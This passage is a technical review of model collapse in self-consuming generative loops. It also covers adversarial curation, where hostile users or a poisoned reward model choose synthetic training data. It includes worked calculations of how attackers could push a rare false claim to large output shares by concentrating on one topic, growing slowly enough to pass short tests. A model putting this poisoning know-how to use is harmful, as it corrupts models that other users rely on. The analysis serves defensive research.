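Kazdan and colleagues tested whether this also held in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. The first was the repeatedly refitted Gaussian, which they ran for 100 rounds with 10 to 1,000 samples a round. The results matched the theory's predictions under both rules.

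The second setting was kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps to form a distribution. A sample from that distribution is an existing data point plus random noise. Under replacement the noise builds up and makes the distribution too wide, unlike the Gaussian, which becomes too narrow. If each bump has variance h², 100 rounds of replacement add 100h² to the variance. Under accumulation, round i adds h²/i to the variance of the pool, so the total added is about 5.2h² after 100 rounds and keeps growing without limit. Kazdan and colleagues prove that the variance stays bounded if the bumps get narrower at a suitable rate as the pool grows. In their simulations on four simple datasets, the loss on real test data rose quickly under replacement and stayed fairly stable under accumulation. In some cases it fell under accumulation, because synthetic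 points filled gaps between the real ones.

The third setting used Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset of instructions and answers. Over ten rounds, replacing the data made the models much worse at predicting real test answers, and accumulating it prevented this at all three sizes.

Kazdan and colleagues also tested their fixed-budget rule, in which each model trains on a random subset of the accumulated data. If the subset is as large as the original dataset, only about a tenth of it is real by the tenth round. They tested the rule in the same three settings and two others, linear regression and pretraining language models on very simple stories. In all five, the test loss was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. The stories are a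 weak test of whether models stay close to human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" ones.

### How much real text is enough

A training set can contain many real examples but a small share of real data, or the reverse. Kazdan and colleagues separated the effects of number and share by fine-tuning the smallest Gemma model on different mixtures of HelpSteer2 examples and synthetic answers. The number of real examples alone explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and their share alone explained 34%. Using both predicted test loss better than using either alone.

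With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones reduced the test loss. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always increased it, and removing all the synthetic examples sometimes helped more than doubling the number of real ones. This agrees with the regression results of Dohmatob and colleagues, in which errors in synthetic data matter more once real data is plentiful. But Kazdan and colleagues discarded synthetic answers longer than 512 tokens, which removed 45% of them, so the shortage of long answers may explain part of the harm. The experiment covers only one round of mixing, so it cannot show whether the damage would build up.

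Wang and colleagues ran a loop with a small language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on Wikipedia articles. Each of the 50 rounds used about a million tokens, of which 0%, 10% or 100% came from new real text. Without real text, the variety of word sequences fell almost to zero and the model became steadily worse at predicting real articles. With 10% real text, or only about five million tokens over the whole experiment, the variety stayed largely intact and predictions kept improving.

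This result does not establish 10% as a general minimum. The experiment tested no share between 0% and 10%, so a much smaller share might have been enough. The experiment also started from a model already trained on a large amount of text, so some of the improvement may reflect adaptation to Wikipedia's style. The sampling method excluded the least likely words at each step, which probably sped up the loss of variety in the fully synthetic loop.

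An earlier study, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), examined language models trained from scratch in every round. Wang and colleagues summarise that when both synthetic and new real data entered the loop, the text remained largely coherent but became less diverse. A loop that preserves the diversity of a pretrained model may therefore not preserve it when each model is trained from scratch.

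### What the scores miss

Most of these conclusions depend on a few average scores, and each score misses certain changes. To calculate the FID, researchers pass real and synthetic images through a recognition network and describe each set of results by its mean μ and covariance Σ. The score is

|μ_real − μ_synth|² + trace(Σ_real + Σ_synth − 2(Σ_real Σ_synth)^½).

The FID does not change if the means and covariances of the image features stay the same, and it barely changes when only rare images do. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1, and one image in a thousand shifts by 10 along it. The FID rises by only about 0.0025. If every image shifted by the same amount, it would rise by 100. Bertrand and colleagues compared generated images with the training set, so a model that copied its training images would have an excellent FID.

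Precision measures the quality of synthetic images and recall measures their variety, but neither measures how often a model produces each kind of image. To calculate recall, researchers draw a ball around each synthetic image, reaching to its fourth or fifth nearest synthetic neighbour, and count the real images that fall inside at least one ball. For precision, they draw the balls around real images and count the synthetic images inside them. If a model produces one kind of image ten times less often than it should, recall may not change, as long as the balls around the remaining examples still cover the real images of that kind. Precision may not change either if other realistic images replace the missing ones.

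Recall is more informative than total variance when the data forms separate groups. Alemohammad and colleagues refitted a model of 25 clusters to its own output for 2,000 generations. Recall tracked the gradual disappearance of clusters more smoothly than total variance did.

A model can keep changing even when its FID is stable. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, EDM's precision fell and its recall rose over the rounds at every mixing ratio, including those with a stable FID. For another type of image model on CIFAR-10, precision rose and recall fell.

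For language models, the test loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to real text, and perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Both rise when a model gives too little probability to things that occur in real text, but they barely rise when it adds things that do not. If a model starts producing an advertisement in place of one document in a hundred and is otherwise unchanged, the probability it assigns to any real document falls by at most 1%. The loss on the whole document then rises by at most about 0.01 nats, or 0.00001 nats per token for a document of 1,000 tokens. That is too small to notice in the test loss, although anyone who read a few hundred of the model's outputs would probably notice the advertisements.

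Wang and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, a method that does not account for meaning. A model could make the same false claim in a thousand wordings and still score well.

### From small experiments to large models

Small experiments can exaggerate the danger from sampling error, which is far larger with only 300 images a round than in commercial training. They can also understate the danger from a systematic difference between real and synthetic data, which matters more as the dataset grows. Model size may matter too, as *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which larger models tend to suffer more from synthetic data while they are still too small to fit their training data exactly.

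The Gemma experiments provide the best evidence about model size, since accumulation worked at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. However, those models were already pretrained, and the loop affected only fine-tuning on a small dataset. Repeating a large model's full pretraining on a mix of human text and its own output is a different process, and the pretraining experiments described above used far simpler text than a commercial model learns from.

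The number of rounds an experiment needs depends on how the error grows. If it follows the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … from the regression theorem, about 85% of its eventual rise occurs within ten rounds, so a short experiment reveals most of the damage. An error that grows by 1% a round rises by only 10% in ten rounds, which could pass for noise, but after 100 rounds it is 2.7 times its starting value. StyleGAN2 got worse over six generations, but six are too few to tell whether the decline would eventually have levelled off.

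Kazdan and colleagues consider collapse unlikely on the real internet, where human data keeps arriving alongside synthetic data from many models. They call their experiments pessimistic because they did not filter the training data for quality, as developers usually do. However, filtering is a form of curation, so the stability theorems do not cover it.

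## What theory says when hostile users choose some of the synthetic data

When users choose which of a model's outputs are used for retraining, they change the proportions of different outputs in the training set. Theories of retraining on curated data therefore start with how large that change can be.

Under the choice rule of Ferbach and colleagues, a person who sees K outputs picks each one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The multiplier H(x) of an output x is K times the probability that x is picked when shown with K−1 random outputs of the same model. It is 1 when x is picked at the chance rate of 1/K, and it reaches its maximum of K when x is always picked. If the next model fits the selected data exactly, one round of retraining on selected outputs alone changes the probability of x from p(x) to p(x) · H(x).

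### Honest choosers without real data

Suppose a model produces two kinds of picture equally often, users see two pictures at a time, and one kind has a reward that is higher by 1. The preferred kind wins 73% of the mixed pairs, so its share rises from 50% to 62%, 72% and 82% over three rounds. Lemma 2.2 of Ferbach and colleagues shows that such a rise continues all the way to the maximum. In each round, the average of e^r increases by at least

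[(K−1)/K] · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward found among the first model's outputs. The increase can stop only when the variance is zero, which means that all remaining outputs have the same reward. Theorem 2.1 identifies the end point. If the first model gives outputs with reward r* a positive probability, the loop converges to exactly those outputs, in the relative proportions in which the first model produced them. Everything else disappears, even if users liked it almost as much.

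When users choose from very large sets of outputs, the probability of x after t rounds is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)), where p₀ is the first model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fitting models to human ratings, gives the same formula if the penalty for departing from the first model has weight 1/t. Each round of curation therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty, even though the developer never measures the reward r.

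### Honest choosers with real data

When the developer adds real data in every round, the update becomes

p_next(x) = [1/(1+λ)] · p_data(x) + [λ/(1+λ)] · p_now(x) · H(x).

In the example with two kinds of picture, the preferred kind now settles at 61% if half the data is real and at 56% if two thirds is, instead of approaching 100%. Theorem 2.3 of Ferbach and colleagues shows that honest users benefit from this shift. If the loop starts at the real distribution, the average of e^r in every later round exceeds that of the real data by at least

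[λ/(1+λ)³] · [(K−1)/K] · Var_data(e^r) / e^(r*).

Theorem 2.4 limits how far the model can drift. If λ is below 1/(K−1), the KL divergence of the model from the real distribution never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K−1)).

The proof bounds how over-represented any output can become. Suppose no output is more than M times as common in the model as in the real data. Selection can multiply an output's share by at most K, and mixing with real data then brings the ratio down to at most (1 + λKM)/(1+λ). This is no larger than M if M = 1/(1 − λ(K−1)), so the ratio never exceeds that value in any round. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio.

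The condition on λ requires the synthetic share to be below 1/K, so a service that shows four pictures at a time needs more than 75% real data. At 80% real data (λ = 0.25), the theorem's bound on divergence is 1.39 nats, and individual outputs could become up to four times as common as they should be. The actual drift can be far smaller. In the example with K = 2 and two thirds real data, the bound is 0.69 nats, but the model settles only 0.0065 nats from the real distribution. A loop that breaks the condition loses this guarantee but may still stay close to the real data.

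Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the same threshold, a real share above 1 − 1/K (or equivalently λ < 1/(K−1)), makes the loop converge to one distribution from any starting model. Small changes in the rewards then move that distribution only slightly. Without real data, small changes can have large effects. Two kinds of output with equal rewards can coexist indefinitely, but a reward difference of 0.001 eventually eliminates one of them.

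Zhao and colleagues allow choosers to differ, but they model the differences as random noise around a shared reward, drawn independently for each output shown. This does not describe an organised group that consistently opposes honest users, because its members' deviations are all in the same direction.

Honest users' preferences may also change in response to what the model produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes drift towards the model's average output. Without real data, any output with a large enough early advantage can come to dominate both what the model produces and what users prefer. A temporary attack might therefore leave honest users wanting what the attacker promoted. With enough real data, every loop reaches the same end point regardless of early advantages. When users' choices are as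 sharp as in the standard rule, the general sensitivity bound behind this result guarantees convergence only if less than about 0.7% of the training data is synthetic. Convergence may well occur at much higher shares.

### Adding a malicious share

Wei and Zhang give a fraction φ of the choices to users who follow a different reward, r̃. The probability of picking x_k becomes

(1−φ) · e^(r(x_k)) / Σ e^(r(x_j)) + φ · e^(r̃(x_k)) / Σ e^(r̃(x_j)),

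where both sums run over the K outputs on display. The question is whether retraining still improves the outputs from the honest users' point of view, as measured by the average of e^r.

Their Lemma 3.1 gives the update without real data for very large choice sets. Averaging e^r over the new distribution yields an exact expression for the change in one round:

(1−φ) · Var(e^r) / Avg(e^r) + φ · Cov(e^r, e^(r̃)) / Avg(e^(r̃)).

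The first term is the improvement due to honest users and is never negative. The second is the contribution of malicious users. The covariance in the second term is positive if malicious users tend to favour what honest users like and negative if they tend to favour what honest users dislike.

For smaller choice sets, Lemma 3.3 replaces this expression with an upper and a lower bound. Wei and Zhang conclude that the honest reward still rises steadily when the covariance is positive, but may fall or fluctuate when it is negative.

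A negative covariance alone does not imply harm, because the honest term may be larger. Suppose e^r is 3 for good outputs and 1 for bad ones, choice sets are very large, and malicious users almost always pick bad outputs. If they make 20% of the choices and the model starts with half good outputs, the share of good outputs rises to 60% after one round and eventually settles at 70%. The covariance is negative throughout, but honest users still end up with better outputs than at the start, though honest curation alone would have brought the share to 100%. If malicious users make 40% of the choices, the good share eventually falls to 40%. In this example, the good share stays at half if malicious users make one third of the choices.

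The lower bound in Lemma 3.3 also needs a correction. When the covariance is positive, the proof should divide it by the largest value of e^(r̃), but the published formula uses the smallest. Suppose e^r is 1 for half the outputs and 9 for the other half, users see two outputs at a time, and half the choosers count as malicious but share the honest reward. The average of e^r then rises by 1.6 in one round, from 5 to 6.6, but the published bound implies a rise of at least 4.4. Using the largest value corrects the bound if malicious users rank every pair of outputs as honest users do.

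The covariance rule is exact for very large choice sets but only a rough guide for small ones, where the sign of the covariance can give the wrong prediction if the two groups agree on some pairs and disagree on others. For example, three equally common outputs could have honest values e^r of 2, 1 and 2.2 and malicious values e^(r̃) of 100, 10 and 1. The covariance is positive, but with K = 2 the malicious choices lower the honest average.

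### How much a hostile minority can gain without real data

The covariance describes the direction of change in one round. The closest analysis of the eventual outcome is *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026). It studies two groups with conflicting preferences rather than attackers, but the mathematics is the same. Each selection follows the first group's reward with probability q and the second group's with probability 1−q. If the choice sets are very large and each group strongly dislikes the other's favourites, the model ends up producing the first group's favourites with a frequency close to q. Under those conditions, if a fifth of the choosers were hostile, their favourites would make up about a fifth of the output.

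The result depends on how much the groups' preferences differ. If each group rates the other's favourites 3 lower than its own, the bounds of Falahati and colleagues put the final share of a 20% minority between about 16% and 21%. If the difference is only 1, the bounds run from zero to 32%, so the minority's favourites might disappear.

Their image experiment suggests that minorities can do much worse than the limiting theory predicts. With q = 0.2, the entropy of the image classes, which measures how evenly the output is spread over them, fell to 0.11 nats. At that entropy, one class made up at least 97% of the output, whereas an 80/20 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.50 nats.

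Small choice sets also weaken a hostile minority. Suppose honest users never pick the attackers' favourite when anything else is shown. If K = 4 and φ = 20%, attackers can multiply the favourite's share by at most 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per round, so a rare favourite dies out. With K = 8 the factor is 1.6, and the favourite settles at about 14% of the output. An attacker whose content repels honest users therefore needs φK above 1, even when the developer adds no real data.

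*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a platform owner who filters outputs before the public chooses among them. If the owner and the public have no favourite outputs in common, the owner's preferences determine which outputs survive, and the public only decides between outputs the owner likes equally. Hostile users could then influence only differences that the owner's filter ignores. But this result depends on the assumption that the next model follows the owner's selection. If both selections fully shaped the training data and choice sets were very large, the owner's and the public's rewards would add up, and the outputs with the highest total would survive. A filter's advantage therefore depends on where in the training process it is applied, as well as on what it measures.

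### Real data and the honest users' reward

Lemma 3.4 of Wei and Zhang adds real data to the loop with a malicious share. It assumes that the first model matches the real distribution and that φ stays constant. After many rounds, the lemma places the average of e^r at or above

Avg_data(e^r) + φ(1+λ) · Cov_min,

where Cov_min is the lowest covariance between e^r and e^(r̃) in any round. If Cov_min is positive, honest users are better off than with the real data alone. If it is negative, the lemma no longer guarantees this, and Wei and Zhang conclude that simply adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

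That conclusion does not follow from the lemma, because the lemma gives only a lower bound on the reward, and the actual reward may be higher. The bound also leaves out the improvement from honest choosers, which may outweigh the damage. Wei and Zhang's experiments with image models test the defence more directly.

The constant in the lemma appears to be wrong as well. Each round's mixing multiplies all earlier effects by the synthetic share λ/(1+λ), so the proof adds up the series

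λ/(1+λ) + [λ/(1+λ)]² + [λ/(1+λ)]³ + …

This series sums to λ, not 1+λ. The λ = 0 case confirms this, because without synthetic data nobody's choices can affect the model, yet the published formula still contains the term φ · Cov_min. When half the data is real, the published constant is twice the correct one. This makes the guarantee weaker than necessary if the covariance is negative, and stronger than is justified if it is positive.

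A larger problem is that an earlier step in the proof omits a division by the average of e^(r̃). Subtracting 10 from every hostile reward changes none of the attackers' choices, because only differences in reward affect the choice rule. But it divides the covariance by about 22,000. The published bound would then guarantee that the attack does almost no harm, although the attack is exactly the same. For very large choice sets, the corrected lower bound is

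Avg_data(e^r) + φλ · min[Cov(e^r, e^(r̃)) / Avg(e^(r̃))],

where the minimum is over all rounds. This version does not change when someone adds a constant to the hostile rewards. It keeps Wei and Zhang's main qualitative point, that a covariance which never turns negative preserves the guarantee and a negative one removes it.

### Limits that hold against any chooser

Some guarantees depend only on how the developer mixes the data, assuming that each model fits its training set exactly and that samples are unlimited. They hold regardless of what the choosers want, how many are malicious, or whether they follow the choice rule.

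A fraction 1/(1+λ) of every training set is real. Even if nobody ever selects a certain kind of output, that fraction still supplies it, so

p_next(x) ≥ p_data(x)/(1+λ).

Every kind of real output therefore keeps at least 1/(1+λ) of its share of the real distribution. When half the data is real, attackers cannot push something that makes up 2% of the real distribution below 1% of the model's output.

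The same argument limits the total change. Hostile users control only the synthetic part of the training set, so at most λ/(1+λ) of the probability can move from one kind of output to another. This limit does not grow with the number of rounds, because every round includes all the real data. It is 50% when half the data is real and 80% when a fifth is. The limit allows very large changes but rules out complete replacement.

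The real data also puts a lower bound on the honest users' reward r. Because e^r is always positive, its average is at least 1/(1+λ) of its average on the real data, whatever the covariance. This bound holds even when Lemma 3.4 gives no useful guarantee.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Because each output's share has a floor, the divergence of the real distribution from the model is at most log(1+λ). This bound holds at any ratio, no matter who chooses the synthetic data, and it also limits how much an attack can add to the model's loss on real items. With half real data, the limit is 0.69 nats per item, or about 0.0007 nats per token for a 1,000-token document. An attack could therefore redirect half of a language model's output while barely changing its loss on real documents.

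Theorem 2.4 of Ferbach and colleagues, which uses the opposite order, also holds under attack. Its proof requires only that selection multiply an output's share by at most K. This is true even if every chooser is malicious, because a chooser can pick only from the K outputs shown, and an output with share p appears among them K·p times on average. The bound −log(1 − λ(K−1)) therefore applies to any mixture of choosers, under the same condition on λ.

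All these limits require a constant share of real data. If a developer accumulates synthetic data without adding new real data, that share shrinks and the limits gradually stop holding. Malicious choices all push the model in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel as the random errors of an undisturbed loop do.

Exact fitting is an idealisation too. A real model might fail to learn something that occurs only a few times in its training data, so the share of such rare content could fall below the theoretical floor.

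### Promoting a rare type of output

A targeted attacker may want to make only one type of output more common, such as articles that contain a particular false claim. The following calculation applies the update rule to such an attack. It does not come from Ferbach and colleagues or from Wei and Zhang.

Suppose the type makes up a small share s of the real data, and the model starts with the same share. Malicious users pick the type whenever it is on display, while honest users are indifferent to it and choose at random. If the type currently has share p, the probability that at least one of K outputs belongs to it is 1 − (1−p)^K. Its next share is therefore

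p_next = {s + λ · [(1−φ)p + φ(1 − (1−p)^K)]} / (1+λ).

While p is small, 1 − (1−p)^K is close to K·p. Setting p_next equal to p then gives the share at which the type settles:

p ≈ s / [1 − λφ(K−1)].

The formula works as long as λφ(K−1) is clearly below 1. When users choose among four outputs, 20% of choices are malicious and half the data is real, λφ(K−1) is 0.6. A type that makes up 0.1% of the real data then settles at about 0.25%. If only a third of the data is real, λφ(K−1) is 1.2 and the approximation fails, because the type grows until it is no longer rare. The full equation then gives a share of about 9%, so cutting the real data from a half to a third increases the type's final share almost 40 times.

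The result also depends heavily on how honest users rate the type. If they rate it one point lower than other outputs, they pick it less than half as often as they would by chance, which counteracts much of the attack. The table gives the final share for both cases, with K = 4, φ = 20% and s = 0.1%.

| Real share of training data | λ | Honest users indifferent | Honest users rate the type 1 lower |
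|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25% | 0.12% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.9% | 0.13% |
| 33% | 2 | 9% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 4 | 38% | 0.24% |

Attackers therefore gain most from changes that honest users do not notice or care about. A false date in an otherwise good article is easier to promote than a badly written article. Wei and Zhang's analysis also misses such changes. If honest users are indifferent, e^r is the same for every output, so its covariance with the hostile reward is zero and its average never changes. That average therefore shows no harm from the attack that raises the type's share from 0.1% to 9%.

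Above the threshold, the final share hardly depends on how common the type is in the real data. When a third of the data is real, a type that occurs once in a million real items still reaches almost 9%. Even a type that never occurs in the real data reaches that share if the model sometimes produces it by mistake, because selection multiplies those mistakes. Below the threshold, such mistakes die out. A type that the model never produces stays at zero in either case.

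Growth above the threshold can be slow. When a third of the data is real, the type's share rises from 0.1% to only about 0.6% after ten rounds and 3% after thirty. A developer who tested the loop for ten rounds might conclude that real data had contained the attack.

Suppressing a type is harder than promoting it. Attackers can promote a type by multiplying its share by up to K in each round of selection, but to suppress it they can only avoid picking it, while honest users and the real data continue to supply it. If malicious users never pick a rare type and honest users are indifferent, its share settles at s/(1+λφ). When 20% of choices are malicious, the type keeps 83% of its proper share if half the data is real and 71% if a third is.

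Accumulating data without adding new real items slows promotion but does not stop it. Suppose every batch has the same size and only the first is real. Under the same assumptions, the t-th batch multiplies the type's share of the pool by 1 + φ(K−1)/t, so over many batches the share grows roughly like t^(φ(K−1)). With K = 4 and φ = 20%, the exponent is 0.6, and after 100 batches the type is about 11 times as common in the pool as in the real data. The share keeps growing until the type is no longer rare.

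Attackers may not need 20% of all choices, because they can concentrate on one topic. Suppose a topic accounts for 1% of both the real data and honest users' requests, and attackers make 1% of all choices on the service, all on this topic. Half the choices on the topic are then malicious. If the developer uses every choice for training, the topic also receives twice as much synthetic data as it would without the attackers. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data overall, the topic has λ = 2 and φ = 50%, so λφ(K−1) is 3 when users choose among four outputs.

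If the model learns each topic separately and honest users are indifferent to a false claim, a claim that appears in 0.1% of real items on a topic ends up in about 46% of the model's outputs on that topic. This happens even though half of all the training data is real. It changes fewer than one in 200 of the outputs across all the service's honest requests, which is well within every overall limit that the real data guarantees.

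## Image-model experiments with maliciously chosen synthetic data

Most experiments on curated image loops use CIFAR-10, whose real images are split equally among ten classes. Researchers start with a model that produces the classes in roughly equal numbers and track each class's share from round to round. This reveals large shifts in the model's output, but not narrow ones.

### Honest choosers

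Ferbach and colleagues ran the baseline, with simulated users and no attacker. They started from a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion models, trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the simulated users selected 2,500 based on rewards from an image classifier. In one run the reward was five times the classifier's estimated probability that an image showed a plane. The model was retrained only on selected images and collapsed to generating planes within ten rounds.

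Another run rewarded any image that the classifier could identify with confidence. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the class shares became increasingly uneven, even though the reward did not explicitly favour any class. When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the run with λ = 1/2 (two thirds real data), the classes stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

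The stable run used the confidence reward, so it does not show that real data stopped the collapse to planes. Ferbach and colleagues published no CIFAR-10 run that combined real data with the plane reward. The update rule for curated loops suggests that at λ = 1/2, planes could never exceed 40% of the output, even if users selected nothing else. If users chose between two images at a time, planes would settle at about 17%.

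Two toy datasets, one of eight Gaussian clusters and one of two interlocking crescents, allow a fairer comparison because the reward was the same with and without real data. When trained on selected data alone, the model converged on the favoured cluster or crescent. With equal amounts of real and selected data, it still generated samples from the other regions, but produced the favoured one more often than it occurs in the real data.

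The FID rose sharply in both CIFAR-10 runs without real data. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the uneven class shares and partly to worse images. Precision rose in all three runs, so a developer who inspected images one at a time might not have noticed a problem.

### The attacker's aim and budget

In Wei and Zhang's experiments, a diffusion model generated 50,000 images a round, and 25,000 of them went into the next training set. The simulated honest users prefer lower-numbered classes. Their reward is 10 minus the class number, so planes (class 0) earn 10, cars (class 1) earn 9, and trucks (class 9) earn 1. If all classes are equally common, the average reward is 5.5. Under the usual choice rule, a user picks a plane over a car 73% of the time and over a truck almost always.

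The attacker is a rival company with a set of comparisons, each recording which of two images honest users prefer. It can reverse the preference in up to 20% of them. This limit accounts for malicious users who fail to make the intended choice and for choices that never reach the training set. The attacker tries to make the resulting reward oppose the honest one as strongly as possible while keeping the two fairly similar overall, because a large difference would be easier to detect. It repeats the attack in every round, using new images from its competitor's latest model.

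Several features of the experiment help the attacker. The attacker knows in advance what fraction of its flips will succeed, and its customers have the same tastes as its competitor's customers. All the reward models also build on VGG11, the type of pretrained classifier that defines the honest preferences, so the attacker starts with nearly the right description of what users care about. A company studying real people's tastes would not have that description.

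### Results without real data

With honest curation, the share of planes grew and the average reward rose steadily. When the attacker flipped 20% of the preferences, the reward fell round after round, and the model ended up producing mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes users liked least. (Wei and Zhang call class 9 "frog" in their text, but their list of classes has it as "truck".) The images stayed recognisable, and their quality did not decline much.

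Wei and Zhang also flipped 20% of the preferences at random. In the main run, the reward rose slightly and then fluctuated. In one of two further runs it kept increasing in the later rounds, and in the other it gradually declined. Random flips should not reverse users' preferences, because about 80% of the comparisons between any two classes still favour the right one, and a reward model with enough data would learn the correct order. The declining run suggests that chance strongly affects these experiments. Wei and Zhang do not report repeated runs for the chosen flips, but chance is unlikely to explain those results, because the reward fell steadily on CIFAR-10 and fell similarly on a second dataset.

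A single round of the attack had a modest effect, and most of the damage came from repeating it. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest curation and between 5.47 and 5.65 with five methods of choosing the flips. Since equal classes would average 5.5, one round of the attack mostly cancelled the improvement expected from honest curation. Only one method pushed the reward below 5.5, by less than 0.03.

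The second dataset, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes. The reward was 100 minus the class number, so users liked beavers best and tractors least. Honest curation again raised the average reward, while the attack lowered it continuously and shifted the output towards classes 60 to 99. The classifier used to simulate users labels only 73% of test images correctly, so their preferences were noisier than on CIFAR-10.

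Wei and Zhang also used eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. The reward favoured points far from one chosen cluster, so users liked the cluster directly opposite best, liked the two beside it somewhat less, and were indifferent among the other five. The model generated 10,000 points each round, and 5,000 of them went into retraining. In the most severe version, the attacker flipped half of all preferences. Random flips at that rate would erase all information about what users like, but an attacker who chooses which preferences to flip can leave a misleading pattern.

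### A poisoned filter and a hostile minority

The 20% is the share of comparisons that the attacker flipped, not the malicious share φ, which Wei and Zhang's theory defines as the fraction of choosers who are hostile. Algorithm 2, in their appendix, trains a reward model on the comparisons after the flips, and this model then selects all the synthetic images for the next round. Honest choices affect the training set only through the poisoned model. In the theory's terms, φ is therefore 100%, with a hostile reward that the attacker has shaped by flipping some of the comparisons.

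In Wei and Zhang's one-round results, the poisoned filter appears to have done more damage than a true 20% minority of hostile users would have. Suppose users choose between two images at a time. A hostile user with exactly opposite tastes picks the image an honest user would have rejected, which cancels one honest choice. If 20% of users are hostile, 60% of the honest improvement remains. Honest curation raised the average by about 0.86, assuming it started at 5.5, so a true 20% minority would have left it at about 6.0. The poisoned filter left it at 5.65 or lower, which is at most about a sixth of the honest improvement.

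The difference grows over many rounds. If each choice is between two images and no real data is added, planes would eventually take over the output despite the hostile fifth. If each choice is among a very large number of images, Falahati and colleagues' result for groups with conflicting tastes implies about 80% planes and 20% trucks, for an average reward of about 8.2. Neither outcome resembles a model that produces mostly horses, ships and trucks.

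Selection by a reward model is still realistic. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the LAION-Aesthetics datasets include synthetic images selected by a model trained on human ratings. A developer who builds a dataset this way is vulnerable to Wei and Zhang's attack, because the reward model applies what it learned from the altered comparisons to every image it scores. If a developer instead trains directly on the pictures users enlarge, as in JourneyDB, each hostile choice affects only the picture chosen. The experiments show how dangerous a poisoned reward model can be, but they do not measure what a hostile minority of users could achieve.

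### Adding real images

Wei and Zhang then mixed real CIFAR-10 images, in several proportions, with images selected by the poisoned filter. The real images moved the class shares back towards an even distribution, but not towards the planes and cars that users preferred. Similarly, in the eight-cluster experiment with half of all preferences flipped, a large amount of real data brought the model close to the real distribution, but not to the clusters that users liked. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding some real data "fails to defend" against the attack.

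Real data restored the variety of classes and brought the model closer to the real distribution. It also reversed part of the attacker's change, since an even distribution contains far fewer horses, ships and trucks than the attacked model produced. It did not produce the improvement that honest curation would have brought. Real images cannot supply this improvement even without an attack, because they contain no information about users preferring planes to trucks. A model that matches CIFAR-10 perfectly has an average reward of exactly 5.5.

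Real data limits how far either honest users or attackers can shift a model's output by selecting synthetic images. If half of the training data is real and each model fits its training set exactly, every class makes up between 5% and 55% of the output, and the average reward stays between 3.25 and 7.75. Without real data, the average reward could be anywhere from 1 to 10.

Wei and Zhang did not run a second loop with the same share of real data and honest curation, which they would have needed to measure the damage done by the attack. They also report no average rewards for the mixed loops. An honest loop with real data would also fall short of the distribution that users prefer, so a model's distance from that distribution cannot be attributed to the attack alone.

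A calculation with the update rule shows how large the difference could be. It assumes that users compare two images at a time, that honest users always pick the class with the higher reward and hostile users always pick the class with the lower reward, and that each model fits its data exactly. In the last column, the poisoned filter completely reverses the honest ranking. The average rewards are long-run values calculated under these assumptions, not results from Wei and Zhang.

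| Real share of training data | All choosers honest | 20% of choosers hostile | Poisoned filter reverses every choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Without real data, users lose 9 points under the reversed filter compared with honest curation. The loss falls to 3.2 points when half the data is real and to 0.8 when 80% is. By this measure real data is an effective defence, but at 80% honest users also lose most of the benefit curation could have given them. With half real data and a 20% hostile minority, users are still better off than they would be with an exact copy of the real distribution.

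"Fails to defend" is therefore accurate for a developer who relies on curation to make the model better than its real data, but "limits the damage" is more accurate if the aim is to stop the model from getting much worse. In their discussion, Wei and Zhang say that real data partially mitigates the attack. In a 2026 study of drifting preferences, Wei, Zhang and colleagues summarise the role of real data in the attack paper as "Improves robustness".

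The mixed-data result does not carry over to narrow attacks. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the real data, so every round includes many real examples that counteract a shift between classes. An attacker might instead promote pictures of ships with a certain company's logo. If the logo were on one ship in a hundred, it would appear in 0.1% of all images, and even a tenfold increase would leave both the share of ships and the honest reward unchanged. No published run in this group of experiments tests such an attack.

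### Follow-up experiments with honest users

No independent group appears to have published a replication of Wei and Zhang's attack. Two follow-ups from 2026, both with Xueru Zhang of Ohio State University as an author, study loops in which all users are honest.

The study of drifting preferences by Wei and colleagues comes closest to the missing comparison. They retrained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds, with 5,000 images in each training set. Users at first preferred planes, and their tastes slowly shifted towards whatever the model produced. When the model was retrained on selected images alone, the share of planes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When users began with a preference for cats, its output shifted towards cats instead. When 90% of the training data was real, the classes stayed nearly balanced in both cases.

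Even without an attacker, users' preferences reduced some classes at intermediate shares of real data. When users initially preferred planes and half the data was real, the frog, horse, ship and truck classes each made up between 5.9% and 7.7% of the output after 20 rounds, compared with 10% in the real data. The theoretical minimum was 5%. With 80% real data, their shares were between 9.7% and 11.3%. These figures can't be subtracted directly from Wei and Zhang's, because the users here always chose from very large sets and the model was of another type.

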